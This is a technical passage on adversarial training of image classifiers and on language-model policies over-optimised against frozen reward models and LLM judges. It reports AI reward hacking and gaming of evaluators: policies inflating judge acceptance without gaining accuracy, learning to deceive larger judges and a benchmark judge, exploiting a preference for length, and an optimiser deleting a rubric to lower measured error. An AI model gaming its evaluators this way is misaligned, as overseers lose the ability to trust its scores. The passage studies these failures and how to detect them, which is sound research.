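Suppose the adversary may change each pixel value of an image $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Experiments on CIFAR-10 often set $\varepsilon$ to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so nobody can try every combination of changes. Attacks instead use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which measures how a tiny change in each value would affect the loss.

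The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step:

$$x_{\text{FGSM}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method raises a pixel value by $\varepsilon$ if the gradient of the loss there is positive and lowers it by $\varepsilon$ if negative. If the loss were linear in the image, this would maximize it exactly, because each pixel would contribute separately and would increase the loss most at its limit.

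Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has gone beyond $\varepsilon$ back to the limit. Including the weight update, training with PGD-10 (PGD with ten steps) needs eleven gradient computations per batch of images, while FGSM needs two. FGSM and PGD approximate the same inner maximum, and each gives a lower bound on it.

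A small example shows how FGSM can miss the maximum. Let the adversary brighten an image by any amount $\delta$ from 0 to 1, and let the loss be

$$L(h, \delta) = 4h\,\delta(1-\delta),$$

where $h$, between 0 and 1, is the network's only weight. The loss is zero at $\delta = 0$ and $\delta = 1$, and it peaks at $h$ halfway between them. With $h = 1$, FGSM finds a positive slope at $\delta = 0$, jumps to $\delta = 1$ and reports a loss of 0. PGD with steps of 0.25 stops at $\delta = 0.5$, where the slope is zero, and reports the true maximum of 1. With $h = 0$ the network is perfectly robust, and FGSM reports 0 for that network too.

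### Networks trained on single-step attacks

Mądry and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in three ways and tested each against both attacks, with $\varepsilon = 8$. The table gives their larger network's accuracy, in percent, and its final loss on the kind of images it was trained on.

| Training images | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
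| Unaltered | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 | 0.0037 |
| FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0056 |
| PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 0.0218 |

The network trained on FGSM images had zero accuracy against PGD. Accuracy can't go any lower, so PGD found the true worst case, and the error rate measured with FGSM was about 95 percentage points too low. Yet this network's training loss was about a quarter of the PGD-trained network's.

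The FGSM-trained network was also more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones, so the disturbances must have been helping it. This is known as label leaking: FGSM uses the correct label to compute the disturbance, which can therefore carry information about that label. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of examples, which the network can overfit. The larger network fit these examples better, with half the FGSM training loss of the smaller one, but both scored 0.0% against PGD.

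FGSM is a reasonable adversary when $\varepsilon$ is small, because the loss is then often close to linear and FGSM finds images similar to those PGD finds. PGD is a stronger search, but training with it takes more computing time. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 8 points, and very small networks trained this way learned only to give every image the same label.

PGD may miss the maximum as well. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient searches would do little better, but it doesn't rule out isolated higher peaks. PGD did fail in a test on MNIST that limited the overall size of the disturbance instead of the change to each pixel. It found no successful attacks even when the allowed changes were big enough to alter what the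 digit looked like, but an attack that doesn't use gradients showed that the network was much more fragile than PGD had suggested. The network had learned to threshold its pixels, which probably left PGD without a useful gradient.

Uesato and colleagues attacked several published defences with a gradient-free search, which tries finite changes in random directions and estimates the slope from the resulting losses. The search cut one defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to below 10%, and another's on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 75% to 0%. They found no comparable drop for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

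### A minimum that disables the attack

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains why training on single-step attacks can fail so badly. A flexible network can bring its loss on FGSM images close to zero by becoming robust, so that no allowed disturbance causes a high loss. It can also do so by making its loss so curved near each image that one gradient step produces a harmless disturbance, while damaging ones remain elsewhere. The paper calls this second outcome a degenerate minimum and compares it to reward hacking. In the brightness example, $h = 0$ is the robust solution and $h = 1$ is the degenerate one, and the FGSM objective has the same value at both.

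FGSM recomputes its attack from the network's current gradient at every training step, so the outer player can change where the attack goes by training the network. It can't do this against a frozen adversary, whose choice stays fixed.

To test for the degenerate minimum, Tramèr and colleagues examined an ImageNet network that earlier researchers had trained on a single-step attack, which moves each image towards the class the network scores lowest. They divided the loss that this attack causes by the loss that a strong multi-step attack causes. This "approximation ratio" averaged 19% for an ordinary network and 7% for the adversarially trained one. These figures are shares of the stronger attack's loss, although the paper describes the first as getting "within 19% of the optimum loss". Its appendix compares the two losses directly, and if the figures were shortfalls, the drop from 19% to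 7% would mean that training had improved the attack. The multi-step attack may also miss the maximum, so the true ratios could be lower still.

The cosine similarity between the directions of the two attacks (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) also fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Flat gradients don't explain this, because the average gradient was larger in the adversarially trained network (0.17 versus 0.10).

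The trained network's error rates on ImageNet show how misleading the training attack had become:

| Test images | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 22.0 |
| Training attack, one step | 26.6 |
| One-step attack computed on a different, undefended network | 36.3 |
| Training attack, two steps | 58.3 |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 64.8 |

An attack made without access to the network caused more errors than the attack that used the network's gradient. Replacing the first of two gradient steps with a random step also made the attack stronger, so following the gradient at the original image was a worse first step than moving in a random direction.

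Tramèr and colleagues added the random step to training on MNIST. The network reached over 90% accuracy against the improved attack, but only 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps. It had overfitted in the same way, to a slightly better search.

### Attacks taken from other networks

Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its attacks from other networks. It starts with a few pre-trained networks whose weights stay fixed. For each batch, it computes the perturbations on either the network being trained or one of these fixed models, picked at random. Attacks often transfer between networks, so perturbations computed on a fixed model can be fairly damaging. Training can't weaken these perturbations, because updating the weights of the network being trained doesn't change the fixed model's gradient.

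This removed much of the distortion. The approximation ratio for the ImageNet network rose from 7% to 13% or 18%, depending on the set of source models, compared with 19% for an ordinary network. For a larger network, the worst error rate over a range of attacks transferred from other models fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. But the method gave no robustness to multi-step attacks computed on the trained network itself.

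Static models bring back some of the weakness of a fixed adversary. If a static model always supplies $\delta = 0.5$ in the brightness example, the solution $h = 1$ has a high training loss, as it should. But a more flexible network could have a loss that peaks at $\delta = 0.25$ and is zero at 0.5 and 1, the perturbations that the two attacks produce.

Tramèr and colleagues prove a guarantee that makes this limit explicit. With high probability,

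$$\text{loss on a future attack} \;\le\; \text{training loss on static attacks} + \text{discrepancy} + \text{sampling error}.$$

The discrepancy for one static attack is based on how often two networks agree on its images and how often they agree on the future attack's images. It is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of networks of the kind being trained, and the theorem averages it over the static attacks. In the theorem's informal version, the guarantee covers only future attacks that aren't "much stronger", on average, than the static ones.

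We can't use the theorem to determine whether a future attack will meet this condition. The bound may also be too loose to be useful. If two networks of this kind agree on every image from the static attacks and on none from the future attack, the discrepancy is 1, and the bound then rules out no value of a loss between 0 and 1. A class of large, flexible networks may well contain such a pair.

An updated version of *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that a stronger transfer attack from 2020 reduced the best network's accuracy to 22%, compared with 73% in the original tests. That network had ranked first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition. The eventual winner, a different defence, averaged 95.3% over the submitted attacks but scored only 11.8% on some of them.

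### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training remained attractive because it takes little compute, and later researchers made it work by tuning the sizes of the random step and the gradient step. Even so, runs that begin well can undergo catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against multi-step attacks collapses partway through training, often within one epoch (a single pass through the training data), while accuracy against the training attack stays high or rises.

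*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a random start doesn't prevent the collapse at larger $\varepsilon$. Without early stopping, FGSM training ended with 0.00% accuracy under attack, compared with about 50% for PGD-10 training. The paper argues that a random start helps because it makes the total disturbance shorter on average, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. It rejects the explanation that a random start helps by making the disturbances more varied.

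Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, do think variety matters, particularly in step size. They tested a collapsed network, trained with a fixed $\varepsilon$, on FGSM steps of many sizes. Accuracy was high for a step of 6 but dropped sharply for a step of 2, so the smaller attack did more damage. This is the hump from the brightness example, where loss is low at the distance the training attack reaches but high on the way there. Their method draws step sizes at random from a range that adapts to the curvature of the loss, and they report that it consistently prevented the collapse.

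A collapsed network can do better on attacked images than on clean ones. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens because the disturbances come to act like backdoor triggers, patterns that a network has learned to associate with a class. One of the paper's networks, trained on FGSM with a random start, finished with 76.62% accuracy against FGSM and 0.00% against PGD. An earlier checkpoint from the same run had 26.01% accuracy against PGD-10, so the network lost robustness later in training.

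### Why the training loss doesn't reveal the collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse of FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks in more detail. In one run, accuracy against PGD-10 on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, while the network still resisted FGSM. Pan repeated the training, saving the weights every 100 batches, and found that between two successive saves PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

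Pan also kept a running average of the weights. Each batch contributed 0.05%, so the latest 100 batches made up only about 5% of the average. The averaged network stayed 44–46% accurate against PGD-10 throughout the collapse, which made it a useful reference for how much accuracy the current weights had lost.

At twelve points around the collapse, Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current weights, recomputing the training attack along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level on every path, but accuracy against PGD-10 fell by 69–77% of its value on the six paths from after the collapse. The training loss was no lower at the collapsed end of the path, so monitoring it during optimisation would have revealed almost no change.

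This can happen because the reported loss is the worst-case risk minus the inner gap, so a change in the weights that raises both equally leaves the loss unchanged. In the brightness example, the worst-case risk and the gap under FGSM are both $h$, so the FGSM loss is zero for every $h$. Its slope in $h is also zero, so gradient descent never reduces $h$. PGD would find $\delta = 0.5$, where the loss is $h$ and its slope is 1, so training would reduce $h$. Danskin's theorem justifies using the slope at a true maximiser, but FGSM no longer finds one.

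Pan argues that the weights drift in such directions under the random noise of training, with almost no force to bring them back. This explains well why a collapsed run doesn't recover, but less well why plain FGSM training collapses, because Pan also finds that the drift there has a persistent bias, which random noise alone wouldn't produce. The rise in clean accuracy may be a clue, since the network is in effect training on clean images once the attack has stopped working.

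Frequent checks give some warning of the collapse. Over the 200–300 batches before it, the cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Teymourian and colleagues instead track the similarity between the gradients before and after the attack step, which takes less computation because training already computes both. In their example, this similarity began to drop about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

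### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan proposes restoring the averaged weights when robustness drops. After each epoch, the method measures accuracy against PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below the best so far, the averaged weights replace the current ones. Pan combines this with a single-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

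Without the reset, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, a suite of four strong attacks. With the reset, all four finished between 50.2% and 50.6%. PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.5% but takes about twice as long.

The four successes are weaker evidence than they look, because only one of those runs ever triggered a reset. If half of all runs collapse, at least three out of four would survive without a reset 31% of the time. Pan ran a more convincing controlled comparison, using the same training with thresholds of 8 and 10 points. The two runs were identical for the first 18 epochs. The 8-point threshold then triggered a reset early enough to stop the collapse, and that run finished at 50.61%. The 10-point threshold triggered a reset an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and that run finished at 7.94%.

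The averaged weights must also still be robust when the reset happens. In plain FGSM training, the biased drift eventually shifts the average too, and the method reached only 38.34%, about the same as the averaged weights without resets.

The reset also depends on a test outside the training objective, which has to be more than slightly stronger than the training attack. During the collapse, accuracy against a three-step PGD attack with small steps rose to 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the network. Pan also tried a version without the PGD test that continuously pulled the weights towards their average whenever the two networks' outputs diverged. It missed a slow collapse in one of five runs, which ended at 7.14%.

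PGD-10 can also miss a collapse. In one run without resets, accuracy against PGD-10 on the held-out images was still 59% at the end of training, but accuracy against 50-step PGD on the test images had fallen to 25.6%. Pan knows of no measurement on the held-out images that would have caught this.

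## What over-optimisation against a fixed judge looks like in experiments

Researchers can expose a collapsed image classifier by running a stronger attack on it. Measuring the quality of a language model's answers is harder because someone has to grade them, and grading many checkpoints of many training runs by hand is expensive. To avoid this expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human graders, a design reused in several later experiments.

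### When the proxy helps before it hurts

The stand-in, called the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these choices to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They froze each proxy and optimised a policy against it by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. The gold model then scored the resulting answers.

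The proxy score kept rising as optimisation continued, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial policy's gold score is set to zero, these formulas fit the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Each method has its own values. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = 2$ with a gain of 1. Reaching that distance means picking the best of about 150 answers. The gain falls back to zero at $d = 4$, but getting there would take about 24 million answers. Halving $\beta$ would double both the peak gain and the $d$ at which it occurs.

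Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the very start of training, because its slope at $d = 0$ is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training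 settings, and they tested only two policy sizes.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the policy's answers moving away from those they trained the proxy on. Normally distributed errors unrelated to quality can't explain the fall, because they would only slow the score's rise. The experiment can't measure how far the gold model's scores differ from people's judgements. If the gold and proxy models share errors, it understates the damage.

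They found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each. This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99% of the variation in the peak, compared with 57% for $M$ itself, but $\log M$ did about as well.

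Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit in a simplified model where true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Ten times as much data raises $K$ by only about 2.3. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by just 40%. The measured peaks are also a best case, because finding them required the gold model.

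More capable models show the same rise and fall. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less correlated with the correct ones. When the policy was rewarded for correctness itself, accuracy peaked at 77.3%.

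Kenton and colleagues then added a second player that learned to criticise the answers before the judge saw them. This kept the correlation stable for much longer and raised the peak to 74.7%, but they had to limit the length of the critiques. Without a limit, the critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments and won almost every time.

### When the judge's errors pay from the start

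Optimising against a proxy doesn't always improve true quality at first. As derived in an earlier section, the average true reward changes with optimisation pressure at the rate $\mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Cov}(e, r^*)$, where $e$ is the critic's error. The gold score rises and then falls when this sum starts positive and later turns negative. If the sum is negative under the initial policy, true quality falls at first. It may then keep falling, as in the example with junk outputs, or recover if the sum later turns positive.

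Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured a case in which optimisation raised the judge's score without improving accuracy. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training made answers like the accepted ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy had gone from 0.21 to 0.20.

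On a sample of 128 problems, Zhou froze the original judge and applied it to wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, so the increase didn't come simply from the judge becoming more lenient.

To see where the extra acceptances came from, let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-positive rate). The acceptance rate is then

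$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f.$$

Before training, the judge's acceptance rate was $0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 = 0.716$, so most of the answers it accepted were already wrong. After training, even if the judge accepted every correct answer, it must have accepted at least 92% of the wrong ones to reach 0.94.

Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

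$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \;\le\; 1 - a.$$

This bound only restates that the judge can't accept more than 100% of answers, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. It is more interesting that training came so close to the bound. With a starting accuracy of 0.209, the largest possible gap was 0.791 if accuracy didn't fall, and the measured gap was 0.735.

Zhou kept accuracy this low by preventing the policy from reasoning before it answered. In a single run where the policy could reason at length, accuracy started at 0.836 and the gap after training was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions where accuracy started at 0.893, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct. The gap of 0.735 therefore shows what can happen when a policy gets most problems wrong, but isn't an estimate for training in general. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

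A control experiment supports the conclusion that the judge's reward caused the inflation. Zhou kept the data and the training algorithm the same but rewarded answers that exactly matched the reference. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than 0.01.

When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, however, exploitation appeared in only three of five runs. In those three, acceptance rose significantly without a matching rise in accuracy. In the other two, acceptance didn't rise at all.

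### Errors that judges share

A different judge might reject the wrong answers that the training judge accepts. Zhou had several other models score the Qwen3-4B policy's answers from before and after training. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that each model accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 |
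| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, including the judges not used in training. The three-family panel accepted an answer only if all its members did, yet it accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the run shown here and 65% on average over three runs. In that run, the panel accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if its members had made their errors independently.

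Using the panel as the training reward raised its false-positive rate from 41% to 73%, and raised that of a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%. Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If a wrong answer looks plausible enough for every judge to accept it, no sensible way of counting their votes will reject it.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much averaging can help. Split each judge's error into a part $c$ that all the judges share and a part $u$ of its own. If the separate parts are independent and equally variable, the average score of $J$ judges has an error with variance

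$$v = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

Suppose both parts have a variance of 0.5. The error of a single judge then has a variance of 1, and the average of five judges has a variance of 0.6. Adding more judges never brings the variance below 0.5.

Searching for high scores magnifies the remaining error. If the errors have light tails and average zero on each prompt, the score of the highest-scoring of $K$ answers overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average. With 32 answers, this bound is 2.6 for one judge, 2.0 for five and 1.9 for an unlimited number.

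Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates an answer by 0.3, they give the same scores as they would if the answer were 0.3 better and they had rated it accurately. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can distinguish these two cases using the scores alone, so someone has to compare the scores with outside evidence of quality.

In their experiment on GSM8K, panels of up to five judges chose among up to 32 answers to each problem. Averaging the scores of five judges, instead of using a single judge, reduced the overstatement by 0.107 and raised the share of chosen answers that were correct by 0.028. More elaborate ways of combining the scores weren't detectably better than the plain average at choosing correct answers. The test is narrow because the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, but we would expect such a modest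 benefit if the judges share many of their errors.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also tried changing the judge's instructions. A judge told to recompute the answer and reject the policy's answer when uncertain still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which remained visible, the false-positive rate fell to 1.2%. Both figures come from the sample of 128 problems.

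The extreme version of this method explains why it works. Suppose the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepts only an exact match. A policy can no longer gain acceptance by making a wrong answer look convincing, because the judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake itself. For every policy, then,

$$\Pr(\text{wrong and accepted}) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{the judge's own answer is wrong}).$$

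Zhou proves a closely related bound on the false-positive rate. The judge solved 93% of these problems on its own, so on problems like them, at most about 7% of any policy's answers can be both wrong and accepted, however long the policy trains against this judge.

The proof doesn't cover a judge that can see the policy's answer while writing its own, because the judge may copy it. The 1.2% is therefore only a measurement. It suggests that the judge rarely copied, and indeed the answer it committed to was correct 97% of the time. A Llama judge with 8 billion parameters had a false-positive rate of 3.5% under the same procedure.

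Zhou also used the judge that solves problems unseen as the training reward. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This reward prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

The method needs a judge that can solve the problems. In a test on programming problems, answering before grading made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters slightly worse, but it helped one with 8 billion. The method also needs answers that a program can compare exactly, which excludes most essays and advice. If the policy solves a problem that the judge gets wrong, the judge rejects the correct answer, so the method is poorly suited to supervising a policy that has become much better than its judge.

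### Twelve pairs of policies and judges

In Zhou's main experiment, the policy judged itself and couldn't reason before answering. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used separate frozen judges and policies that wrote out their solutions. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out GSM8K problems before reinforcement learning. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and came from several model families. The table shows results for five of the 12 policy-judge pairs, averaged over repeated runs.

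| Judge | Policy | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at step 150 | Acceptance at start | Acceptance at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it, but no pair's mean accuracy rose by more than 0.04 at any checkpoint. An accuracy measured on 200 problems has a standard error of about 0.035, so small gains could have gone undetected.

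The last row also shows that Zhou's ceiling only holds if we use the current accuracy, because training against a bad judge can destroy accuracy that the policy already had. The final gap between acceptance and accuracy is 0.98, well above the 0.67 that the starting accuracy would allow.

To check whether accuracy stayed flat because the training recipe could not improve accuracy, Wang ran the same recipe with the correct answers as the reward, twice for each policy. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.096), and the smaller policy's rose by 0.022 (−0.015 to 0.059). The judge's reward therefore seems to explain the missing gain for the larger policy, but the recipe itself may be too weak to produce a detectable improvement in the smaller one in 150 steps.

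Accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, for instance from 0.50 to 0.72 for the larger policy with the 7B judge, which could have misled an observer. Wang checked four of the rising pairs and found that the policies had mostly become less random. Their sampled answers agreed more often with the answers that were already most likely, and the accuracy of those answers barely changed.

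Better judges were harder to exploit. Wang measured a judge's quality before training by the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. He measured the depth of exploitation by how much the false-positive rate rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. For the smaller policy, this share levelled off at 0.37 with the Qwen2.5-7B judge and at 0.98 with the Qwen2.5-1.5B judge. Over all 12 pairs, the rank correlation between quality and depth was −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14.

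Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less deeply, as Gao and colleagues found for reward models. But size was a poor guide across families. Judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families levelled off at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

Exploitation may instead depend on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. Two comparisons Wang specified in advance count against this, because the judge in the pair with the larger capability gap was exploited sooner both times. But the 12 pairs share judges and policies, and their data can't statistically separate the effect of the judge's own quality from that of the gap, for either the speed or the depth of exploitation.

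Only one judge was smaller than its policy. It solved about as many problems as the policy and came from a different family, so the study provides little evidence about judges clearly weaker than the policy. Kenton and colleagues studied such judges and found that weakening them further made exploitation faster.

### Exploitation through selection and prompts

An optimiser can exploit a judge without changing the policy's weights. Zhou had a model with 1.7 billion parameters write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then used the same model as a judge to select one per problem. The acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points with a single program per problem, and by 59 points when the judge chose from 16. The chosen programs passed hidden tests 29% of the time, compared with 27% for a single program.

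Changing a model's prompt can have the same effect. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes an automatic optimiser that revised the prompt of a system that looks for defects and explains its findings. The judge's approval rate for the explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt adopted vocabulary that the judge rewarded. The system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

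The flaw may also lie in the software around the judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a loop meant to bring a model's ratings of code closer to reference ratings. The optimiser proposed deleting the entire scoring rubric from the prompt. The model's replies then contained no ratings, so the software recorded a default of 3 out of 5 every time. Since 3 was close to the average reference rating, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop adopted the broken prompt.

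These are individual incidents from small test suites, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. They also show why limiting the length of a prompt edit is no substitute for a KL penalty, because an edit as simple as deleting a rubric can change every answer the model gives.

### A check that training never uses

According to Lambert, the usual sign of over-optimisation is that the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and decline. Lambert adds that answers often become wordy and confident without being more helpful. But style alone is an unreliable sign. In Zhou's main experiment, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average after training. In a pair where Wang compared lengths, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were about as long as the others.

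Testing on new prompts doesn't reveal over-optimisation if the same judge scores the answers. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that the reward on held-out prompts rose along with the training reward. This is evidence that the policy hadn't merely memorised its training prompts, but the paper acknowledges that it has no independent check of the judge. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge's reward on held-out problems kept rising while accuracy on the same problems fell.

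A stronger judge that takes no part in training is a better check, but a policy may fool that one too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies against small judges and evaluated them with a larger one. The larger judge's scores eventually fell when the small judges scored without reasoning first, as in the work of Gao and colleagues, but became very high when the small judges reasoned first. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that these policies had learned to deceive the larger judge. The same kind of answer also deceived the judge of a public benchmark.

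An outside judge can also provide evidence of improvement. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used a fixed safety judge's probabilities as the reward. The amount of harmful output passing the safety judge, as measured by a separate judge, fell in all 11 runs.

Zhou's and Wang's experiments exposed the problem by comparing the policy's answers with known correct answers, which the judge never saw and the judge-based reward didn't use. For programs, hidden tests can serve the same purpose. Where no automatic check exists, people can grade a random sample of the policy's answers. At each checkpoint, developers can compare the judge's acceptance rate with the true accuracy on the same answers, and track the false-positive rate separately. If acceptance rises while accuracy stays flat or falls, the judge is overrating the new answers.

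Grading 100 answers measures accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to make a gap as large as Zhou's obvious. Reliably detecting a four-point change takes a few thousand graded answers.

The graded answers used as a check also have to stay out of the optimisation. Developers who keep whichever checkpoint or prompt does best on those answers are optimising against them too. Wahi therefore freezes the held-out cases and hides them from the models that propose changes. Developers who want to stop training at the peak need one set of graded answers to find it and another to measure how good the chosen policy is.

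## Retraining the critic as the policy changes

When graded answers show that a frozen judge overrates the policy, developers can collect more grades, retrain the judge and resume training against the new version. The theory of repeated games gives the conditions that an adversary retrained this way must meet before the outer player has a guarantee.

### Regret in a repeated game

Suppose the two players meet $T$ times. In round $t$ the adversary picks a case $q_t$ using what it saw in earlier rounds, and the outer player replies with a best response $\theta_t$. At the end, we compare the loss the adversary inflicted with the loss it would have inflicted by playing one case, picked with hindsight, in every round. The average shortfall per round is the adversary's regret:

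$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = \max_{q \in Q} \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\theta_t, q) \;-\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\theta_t, q_t).$$

A frozen adversary plays $q_0$ every round, so the outer player can keep giving the same reply $\hat\theta$. All the terms in each sum are then equal, and

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = \max_{q \in Q} f(\hat\theta, q) - f(\hat\theta, q_0) = G(\hat\theta).$$

A frozen adversary's average regret therefore equals its inner gap. For the two-group model under the 90/10 mix, it is 0.72 regardless of the number of rounds.

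Let $V = \min_\theta \max_q f(\theta, q)$ be the lowest worst-case risk that any single $\theta$ can have. Rearranging the definition of regret gives

$$\max_{q \in Q} \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\theta_t, q) = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\theta_t, q_t) + \mathrm{Reg}_T \;\le\; V + \mathrm{Reg}_T.$$

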